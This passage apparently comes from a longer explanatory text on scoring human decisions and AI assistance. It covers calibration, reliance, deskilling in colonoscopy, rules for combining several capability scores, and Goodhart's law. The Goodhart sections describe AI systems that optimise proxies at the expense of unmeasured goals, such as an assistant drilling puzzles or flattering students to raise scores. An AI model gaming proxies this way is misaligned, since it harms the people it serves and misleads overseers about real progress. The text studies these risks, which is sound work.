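Expected utility depends on the person as well as the odds. Suppose Grace is offered Hana's bet, but she needs her last £10 for the train to a job interview. If winning £5 has a utility of 5 for her and missing the interview has a utility of −40, the bet's expected utility is 5/6 × 5 − 1/6 × 40 = −2.5, so she should refuse. An examiner who marked people by their average winnings would mark her down for this good decision.

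The Brier score is a common way to grade probability estimates. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If a doctor says a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having an infection and he has one, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If he doesn't, it is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and averaging over many patients reduces the effect of luck.

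Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose three of ten patients are infected, and one doctor gives every patient a 30 per cent chance. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish the infected patients from the others, and his average score is 0.21. A colleague gives the three infected patients 90 per cent and the other seven 10 per cent. Her calibration is slightly worse, because all the patients she rated at 90 per cent were infected, but her score is 0.01 and her advice is far more useful.

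The standards can also conflict. A driver who thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of crashing next year and a 10 per cent chance of not crashing is consistent but probably far too pessimistic. Grace might estimate her chances accurately and choose the course with the highest expected salary, but be pursuing an aim that she took over from her father and would reject on reflection. The student who cannot rank law against music may have thought hard about her values, but an expected utility calculation needs a number for each career. Without those numbers, an examiner can only check that she has not passed over a better option.

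### Whose aims the examiner uses

Decisions are easiest to score when the examiner fixes the aim, such as making money or staying healthy, but the capability approach leaves adults to choose their own aims. A man who fasts and a volunteer who accepts a dangerous posting would both fail a test based on health, although each may have chosen well. A company that trained an assistant to raise people's scores on such a test would be training it to steer them towards the examiner's idea of a good life.

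If the examiner uses people's own aims instead, the problem of adaptive preferences returns. Asking about their considered values would help, but someone has to judge whether they have thought about those values freely and for long enough.

The examiner could try to avoid the dispute by testing only skills that people need whatever their aims. Psychologists have built a test that mostly does this.

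### The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery

In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff adapted seven tasks from laboratory research on decisions. The current version of the test has six, because the seventh proved unreliable. The table uses sample questions from UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* and groups the tasks by the skills that *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* describes.

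| Skill | Task | Example | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging beliefs | Consistency in risk perception | Give the chance of having a car accident next year and the chance of driving accident-free | The two chances add up to 100 per cent |
| Judging beliefs | Recognizing social norms | Estimate how many people of one's age think stealing is sometimes acceptable | Estimates for 16 such behaviours rank them as people's actual answers do |
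| Judging values | Resistance to framing | Choose how to protect endangered animals, with the results described as gains and later as losses | The same choice both times |
| Judging values | Resistance to sunk costs | Decide whether to go on eating a large dessert when full | Stopping |
| Combining beliefs and values | Applying decision rules | Pick a DVD player for someone who insists on a very reliable brand | Following her rule |
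| Knowing one's limits | Under/overconfidence | Judge 34 statements true or false and say how sure one is | Average confidence matches the share of right answers |

Most of these tasks don't assess people's aims, and the question about the DVD player gives them one to follow. The dessert question is an exception, because someone who thinks it wrong to waste food has a reason to finish the dessert but would lose marks for saying so.

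The confidence task is also easier to pass than it should be. Suppose someone is certain about half the statements and gets only half of those right. She thinks she is guessing on the rest, but gets them all right. Her average confidence and her share of right answers are both 75 per cent, so she gets full marks. Her Brier score would be 0.375, twice as bad as if she had said 75 per cent every time.

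People who do well on one task tend to do only slightly better on the others. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, found an average correlation of 0.15 between the tasks. The total score has a correlation of 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Like tests of rational thinking, the battery therefore partly measures intelligence.

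The test measures more than intelligence, though. In the 2018 study, 146 people took a youth version at 19 and the adult version at 30. Their total scores correlated at 0.50, and at 0.33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Among the parts of the test, the correlation was 0.55 for applying decision rules but close to zero for consistency about risk and for how well people's confidence matched their knowledge. The two versions had different questions, which may partly explain the low correlations.

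### From the test to people's lives

*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) compared the decision-making test scores of 360 adults in Pittsburgh with the bad outcomes they had experienced. Participants reported which of 41 such outcomes had happened to them, mostly over the previous ten years. The researchers counted only outcomes that could have happened to each person, so people who had never flown got no credit for never missing a flight.

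People who scored in the top half on the test had experienced 24.8 per cent of their possible bad outcomes, against 32.3 per cent for those in the bottom half. The correlation between test scores and outcomes was 0.29, so the test accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. The gap was much larger for some outcomes. Among renters, 3.4 per cent of high scorers had lost a home before the lease ran out, compared with 23.6 per cent of low scorers. But high scorers with credit cards were more likely than low scorers with cards to have owed over $5,000 on them.

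Poverty explains part of the pattern. Controlling for age and socio-economic status shrank the link between the test and the outcomes by about two-fifths, and for bankruptcy the link almost disappeared. Poorer people may face harder choices and have fewer ways to limit the damage. Someone who can't pay both the rent and the electricity bill may choose sensibly and still lose her electricity. A program that scored decisions by their results would rate her judgement as poor when the cause was her small capability set.

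Including divorce in the list of bad outcomes also assumes a view about people's aims. Vasanti's life improved after she left a violent husband. Parker and his co-authors acknowledge that divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, but they still count it against a person in their total.

### Trusting an AI too much, or in the wrong cases

Researchers usually say that a person relies on an AI system appropriately if she accepts its recommendation when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. This definition depends on the outcome, so someone who sensibly accepts every answer from an assistant that gets 96 per cent of puzzles right counts as over-relying on it each time it is wrong.

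Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The gap between them has two parts:

- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.
- *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

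Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 40 of the 50 sharp scans, and the doctor is right on 40 of the 50 blurred ones.

| How the doctor decides | Times she follows the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the AI, or always trusts herself | 100 or 0 | 50 |
| Follows the AI on every sharp scan and no blurred one | 50 | 80 |
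| Follows the AI on every sharp scan and 10 blurred ones | 60 | 74 |
| Follows the AI on 35 sharp scans and 25 blurred ones | 60 | 56 |

If the last row describes what she actually does, she gets 24 fewer decisions right than the ideal. Following the AI 60 times instead of 50 accounts for only 6 of these. The other 18 come from not using the quality of the scan to decide when to follow the AI. A manager might notice that she trusts the AI too much and tell her to trust it less. If she then followed it in ten fewer cases, chosen at random, she would get about 55 right instead of 56.

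Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment that used questions from an American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to rely on it too much. People did over-rely on it, but this accounted for little of their lost performance, most of which came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, which is more useful than a general warning.

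In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from also consulting a person. A company that ran only this experiment might wrongly conclude that people can't work well with AI.

Both losses depend on a payoff that the researchers choose. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with predictions of whether defendants will be re-arrested, and pay people for each correct answer. This treats wrongly labelling someone dangerous as no worse than wrongly labelling him safe, a moral judgement that many people would dispute. Grace's choice of career has no correct answer to reward, so researchers would have to settle her aims before they could calculate either loss.

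### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of earlier experiments. They distinguished augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. They found no synergy on average, and the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Those experiments are older than most of the AI systems now in use, so the average is weak evidence of how well people work with current ones.

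Later work has not overturned the finding. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that AI usually improves people's performance but that synergy remains rare. They think designers have focused too narrowly on explanations and trust, and should also examine whether people agree on what counts as a good solution and whether people keep their skills and control over the decision. These proposals come from workshops and a reading of the literature, and the researchers have not tested whether following them produces synergy.

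Evidence from medicine differs by task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

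AI helped more with breast screening. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 participants, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. The trial compared AI support with standard practice, but it can't show synergy because it had no group whose scans the AI read alone.

If the AI were most accurate on its own, a system that maximised accuracy would take the decision away from the doctor. A patient might welcome that for reading a scan. But an accurate diagnosis doesn't settle whether she should accept a treatment that may lengthen her life but make it less pleasant. She has a reason to decide that herself, even if a computer could predict her answer, because making the decision is an exercise of practical reason.

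### Endoscopists after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) before they began using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations without AI (145 of 648) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

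However, the study was observational, so its before-and-after comparison does not show that AI caused the fall. Different patients came in the two periods, and other things may have changed, such as how busy the doctors were. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

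A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
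|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before, although six of the 13 doctors got worse.

Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Doctors who expect the screen to alert them may look around less, then start looking properly again once they know it won't. In that case, they would have kept the skill but stopped using it, like Farid with his puzzles.

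But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. The less experienced doctors had many months of extra practice by the final phase, which may have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The doctors estimated each polyp's size by eye, and the researchers counted only the larger ones, although much of the benefit of AI in the earlier randomised trial came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to start using AI and others to continue without it, then have both groups examine patients without AI at regular intervals.

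## Optimising several human capabilities at once

Suppose Grace's college wants to buy one AI assistant for all its students. It tries four for a year, then tests the students, without help, on reasoning, knowledge transfer and decision quality. The table shows invented figures for their gains over students who had no assistant, in points out of 100.

| Assistant | Reasoning | Knowledge transfer | Decision quality |
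|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning coach | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutor | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Decision adviser | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Generalist | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the four dominates another. The generalist does worse than each specialist in one dimension and better in two. The college needs a rule for choosing among them, and the usual rules give different answers.

| Rule | Choice | What else the college would have to accept |
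|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A specialist | A big enough gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another |
| Geometric mean of the gains | Generalist | Gains of (50, 50, 0) score zero |
| Worst dimension first | Generalist | Gains of (50, 50, 1) lose to (2, 2, 2) |
| Lexicographic, with reasoning first | Reasoning coach | Gains of (8, 50, 50) lose to (9, 0, 0) |
| Threshold of 1 in each dimension | Generalist | Gains of (50, 50, 0.9) are unacceptable |
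| Keep every undominated option | All four | Somebody still has to choose |

### Why no weights select the generalist

If the weights add up to 1, the generalist's weighted sum is always 2. At least one of the three weights must be 1/3 or more, so the specialist in that dimension scores at least 9 × 1/3 = 3. A college that starts by asking students for weights therefore rules out the generalist whatever weights they give, although a student could sensibly prefer it.

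A defender of weighted sums can reply that the generalist should lose, because each student would gain 3 points in every dimension if she spent a third of the year with each specialist and gained in proportion. This is a good reply if the college can afford all three specialists and students can learn something in a few months with each. But if the college instead assigned a different specialist to each third of its students, its averages would also rise by 3 points in every dimension, even though no student would improve in more than one.

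### How far one gain makes up for another

Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers several of these rules:

score = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + w₃x₃ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the scores in each dimension, the weights add up to 1, and p controls how much a high score makes up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes a geometric mean, like the one in the Human Development Index, and as p approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. With equal weights, the specialist scores 3 when p is 1 but only 1 when p is ½. The generalist always scores 2, which is higher than the specialist's score when p is below about 0.73.

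Prunty and colleagues wanted to judge which AI systems suited which kinds of work. To find the weights, they asked 410 employees to share 100 points among the five cognitive capabilities most essential to each of their main activities. The researchers set p to 0 themselves, as a natural midpoint. They could not have derived it from the survey, because two people can agree that reasoning and decision quality are equally important but disagree about whether a gain in one makes up for no gain in the other.

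The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose that students begin with 50 points in each dimension and the college compares their final scores instead of their gains. The reasoning coach takes them to (59, 50, 50), with a geometric mean of 52.8, and the generalist takes them to (52, 52, 52), with a mean of 52, so the coach now ranks higher. Using gains would favour the generalist, but can produce badly wrong rankings when some gains are negative. An assistant with gains of (−2, −2, 9) has a product of 36, against 8 for the generalist, because multiplying the two losses gives a positive number.

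### Who sets the threshold

With a threshold of 0, all four assistants pass. Above 0 and up to 2, only the generalist passes, and above 2 none does. An administrator who has seen the results could therefore pick a threshold to suit a favourite supplier, so the college should at least set it before the trial.

Nussbaum's thresholds apply to what each person can do, not to how much a product helps. Suppose the minimum is 60 points in each dimension and Grace scores 70, 55 and 70, with the 55 in knowledge transfer. The tutor would raise that score to 64, while the generalist would raise it only to 57. Requiring a minimum gain is a reasonable rule for buying software, but here it would select the generalist and leave Grace below the threshold.

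If the college requires a gain of 3 in each dimension, it needs another rule for when no assistant meets all three minimums. Skalse and Abate (2024) define several rules it could use in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. One ranks options by how many thresholds they meet. Each specialist meets one and the generalist meets none, so the generalist comes last. Another maximises one quantity subject to a minimum for a second, and if no option reaches the minimum, it picks the one that comes closest. A version for three dimensions could pick the assistant whose largest shortfall is smallest. The generalist's largest shortfall is 1 point and each specialist's is 3, so the generalist comes first.

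The college could also buy nothing. If it does buy an assistant, the program should report that none met the standard, rather than return only its top choice, so that the students who still fall short have a claim to further help.

In practice, sometimes no option meets the thresholds. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, describe a test from the technology company Gloo that scores language models on seven dimensions of a good life. They set a target of 90 out of 100 in every dimension, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". The highest score by any of the 28 models in any dimension was 88. A program that rejected every model below the target would have had none to recommend, but the researchers could still rank the models by their overall scores.

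### Letting students choose

The college could instead drop the dominated assistants and offer the rest to its students. Grace could then choose the tutor, and a classmate could choose the generalist. Choosing would give both some practice in deciding what they want to learn.

If the program that draws up the list uses weights, Sen's method would have it drop an assistant only when a single rival beats that assistant under every reasonable weighting. If every weighting counts as reasonable, the generalist stays, because it beats each specialist whenever that specialist's dimension has a weight below 2/9. A program that kept only the assistants that come first under some weighting would drop the generalist, which never comes first. A programmer could easily confuse the two rules because they sound almost the same.

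Offering students a choice of assistants costs more than buying one, and with ten dimensions the list might be too long for anyone to read. The college would also have to decide which assistant a student gets if she does not choose.

### The argument for a hidden metric

One argument holds that any system that has to act has a single metric, even if nobody wrote it down, because whatever it chooses must be best by some measure. Whether this is true depends on how much we require of a metric.

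We can always find a score that a system's behaviour maximises, by giving 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward after each action. Any policy, or complete way of behaving, that ignores the past and involves no randomness is optimal under some reward. But such a score does not help anyone predict what the system will do when its options change.

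A more useful metric would rank all policies as the designer does, including the bad ones, because a learning system rarely finds the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward for each action can do this only if the designer's ranking matches a weighted sum of the separate objectives. Apart from a few degenerate cases, such a reward cannot express lexicographic priority, thresholds, or a rule that judges a policy by its worst dimension.

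A coin toss shows why a single reward can't reproduce the worst-dimension rule. If only reasoning and knowledge transfer count, a program that tosses a coin to choose between the coach and the tutor has an expected gain of 4.5 in each dimension. Its worst expected gain is therefore 4.5, compared with 0 for the coach or the tutor alone, so the rule prefers the coin toss to both. But the expected reward from the toss is the average of the rewards from the coach and the tutor, so it can't be higher than both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives conditions under which one reward, or several, can single out a set of acceptable policies.

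A defender can answer that the lowest expected gain is a single number, and that a program can rank policies by it. But this number doesn't set a fixed rate for trading points of reasoning against points of decision quality, and the designer can't divide it into rewards for individual actions.

A program can also act without a consistent ranking. Suppose it keeps the college's current assistant unless another dominates it. If the college has the generalist, the program turns down the coach. If the college has the coach, the program turns down an improved generalist with gains of (3, 3, 3). No single ranking fits both decisions, just as none fitted the student who would keep whichever job she had, even when offered the other with £500 added. One could defend the claim by scoring each assistant together with the one the college already has, but with enough detail of this kind, some score will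 fit any behaviour.

The hidden-metric argument therefore conflates a rule for choosing with a measure of value. If two assistants pass every threshold and the college tosses a coin, the winner isn't worth more than the loser. Treating it as worth more can do harm later. For example, a program trained on the college's purchases might rate the generalist's 2 points in each dimension above the tutor's 9 in one, and take the tutor away from students like Grace.

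Capability is especially hard to express as a reward because it concerns what people could do. Skalse and Abate also study "modal" tasks, which depend partly on what a system could have done. One example is a rule that the system must always be able to return to where it started. They prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express these tasks either. A designer can have the system estimate what people could do and include the estimate in its description of the current situation. But the estimate is a proxy, and the system may learn to raise it without helping anyone.

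### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Optimising a proxy often advances the real goal at first but sets it back beyond some point. The paper finds that this happens with high probability in a wide range of simulated environments.

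*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways for a proxy to fail. In "regressional" failure, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest one. If chance accounts for half the variation in the college's test results, then on average about half of the winner's lead is real. A buyer can allow for this by discounting high scores. "Extremal" failure is harder to foresee, because a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. For example, practice scores may be a fair guide to learning until a tutor starts giving away the answers.

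Leaving something out of the objective can also do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, everything missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can still raise its score by taking resources from those things.

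Their example is a website that recommends content and measures advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not diversity or community well-being. The same happens with three capabilities if a college rewards an assistant for improving reasoning and decision quality but leaves out knowledge transfer because testing it takes weeks. To represent limited teaching time, let the squares of the three scores add up to 100. The table shows how the scores change as the assistant optimises.

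| Reasoning | Decision quality | Knowledge transfer | Measured total | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8.2 | 8 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 12 | 17.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 14 | 15.4 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises at every step, while the full total peaks and then falls below its starting value. The last step raises the measured total by only about 0.1 and eliminates the remaining knowledge transfer.

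The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a similar result about employees in 1991. An employee divides his effort among several tasks, and his employer can measure only some of them. If working harder at one task makes the others more burdensome, a larger bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Schools that pay teachers for test results may therefore get less teaching of anything the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks very well.

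A fixed salary works only if employees do some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of pride or habit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no such motives, so changing the weights on what it measures can't protect what it doesn't. They suggest letting people revise the objective at regular intervals, so that the college could add knowledge transfer once it noticed that it was declining. This requires someone to test for knowledge transfer occasionally, even while it isn't part of the reward.

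Another precaution is to optimise less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an abstract model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, an imperfect proxy can still lead to better results than people get now. Heitzig and Potham similarly made their robot choose partly at random instead of maximising its objective.

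Some proxies remain useful even when a system optimises them heavily. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum from "strong" cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. The outcome depends on how the proxy differs from the goal, and a designer may not know how the two differ until the system has already optimised the proxy a great deal.

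### Averages that hide a decline

Even when a measure includes every dimension, its overall score can hide a loss in one of them. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored AI models on how well they talk to people who need emotional support. One of the nine dimensions was restraint, or knowing when to listen rather than give advice. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the restraint score fell by 2.44 on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32.

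This was the only fall in restraint of more than a point among 26 pairs of successive models, so it is evidence that averages can hide a large decline, not that they often do. Other AI models did the scoring, and their scores agreed only moderately with ratings from people in real conversations. The study also measured model performance, not what happened to the people being supported. But whatever the scores measure, a fall of 2.44 in one of nine equally weighted dimensions lowers the mean by only 0.27.

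Giving priority to the lowest-scoring dimension wouldn't always reveal such a fall. If students' scores go from (90, 50, 90) to (55, 50, 90), the lowest score stays at 50 even though reasoning has fallen by 35 points. To catch such declines, a college has to compare each score with its earlier value and decide in advance how large a fall would make it stop using an assistant.

Huang and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to listen instead of advising raised its restraint score by 3.46, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. The model could show restraint but usually didn't, much as Farid can check his answers but seldom does. A one-line instruction may not work as well for students who have lost a skill.

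### Counting one skill three times

Reasoning, knowledge transfer and decision quality overlap. A student who learns to use probabilities may solve more puzzles, apply the idea to new problems and make better bets. Suppose that each score combines a shared skill, g, with something of its own:

reasoning = g + r, knowledge transfer = g + t, decision quality = g + d

The sum of the scores is 3g + r + t + d, so the shared skill counts three times. An assistant that taught only probability and raised g by 3 would show gains of (3, 3, 3) and dominate the generalist, even if the generalist had taught three separate things.

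Double counting affects the rules differently. The lowest of the three scores is g plus whichever of r, t and d is smallest, so the worst-dimension rule counts the shared skill only once. With thresholds, one lesson may lift a student above all three minimums. Counting all three gains is correct, because she can now do three things that she couldn't do before.

Merging scores that rise and fall together is a common remedy. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 cognitive capabilities, dropped two because the scores from their AI raters differed too much, and combined the other 16 into eight. They point out that scores for two conceptually distinct capabilities can still rise and fall together, because difficult tasks tend to need both.

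Merging the scores is risky once a system starts optimising the result. Students who reason well may also decide well today, but Goodhart warned that such statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control. An assistant trained on a merged score could raise it by drilling students on puzzles, without improving their decisions. The college would do better to record the three scores separately and adjust for overlap only when it compares assistants.

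Some capabilities overlap because one is a means to another. If knowledge is useful only because it leads to better decisions, a score for decision quality already includes its value. But a student may also want to understand compound interest for its own sake. Correlations between test scores can't show how much of her knowledge to count separately, so someone has to ask her.

### Measures of human benefit from AI

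Hilliard and colleagues' test shows how much depends on the list of dimensions. Five of their seven come from a Harvard programme on human flourishing: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. Financial stability comes from the same programme's work on keeping those five secure. They included faith because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The test has 1,229 questions, some taken from professional exams and others that ask for advice. AI judges mark the advice, and the overall score is a geometric mean.

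Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another. OpenAI's model o3 had the highest overall score, 72, although it scored only 43 on faith. An ordinary average of its seven scores would be 73, so using the geometric mean barely lowered its result despite this weakness. Leaving out faith would raise the overall score to 78, so including faith affected o3's result more than the choice of average did.

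Their judges also score an answer in any other dimension they find relevant. If a model suggests discussing retirement savings with one's family, the answer can earn marks for relationships as well as finances. This rewards advice that considers a person's whole life, but it also lets one sentence raise several scores. The test rates only the answers, so it can't show whether anyone who followed the advice became healthier or saved more.

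In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, and propose following people over long periods to see whether an assistant makes them more independent, skilled and resilient or leaves them relying on it. Because such studies are slow, they also suggest two short-term signs of progress. The first is whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. The second is "scaffolded success", or helping users finish a task while they build the skills to do it alone or supervise it expertly.

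Scaffolded success fits the capability approach well because it includes what the person can do afterwards. Feeling competent is a weaker guide, because people can misjudge how much they have learned, as the Turkish pupils did. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that short-term signs will give developers faster feedback, but training a system on them would create the pressure that Goodhart described. For example, an assistant could make students feel competent by praising them.

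Scaffolded success also has two parts, finished work and learning, and Laukkonen and colleagues do not specify how much of the first would make up for a lack of the second. They call alignment with flourishing "currently poorly-defined" and leave open who should define it and how to judge success. They want many communities and institutions to share these decisions and users to set their own goals. Grace's college could then set its own thresholds and Grace could choose her own assistant, but the proposal has no rule for what the assistant should do if her goals conflict with the college's.
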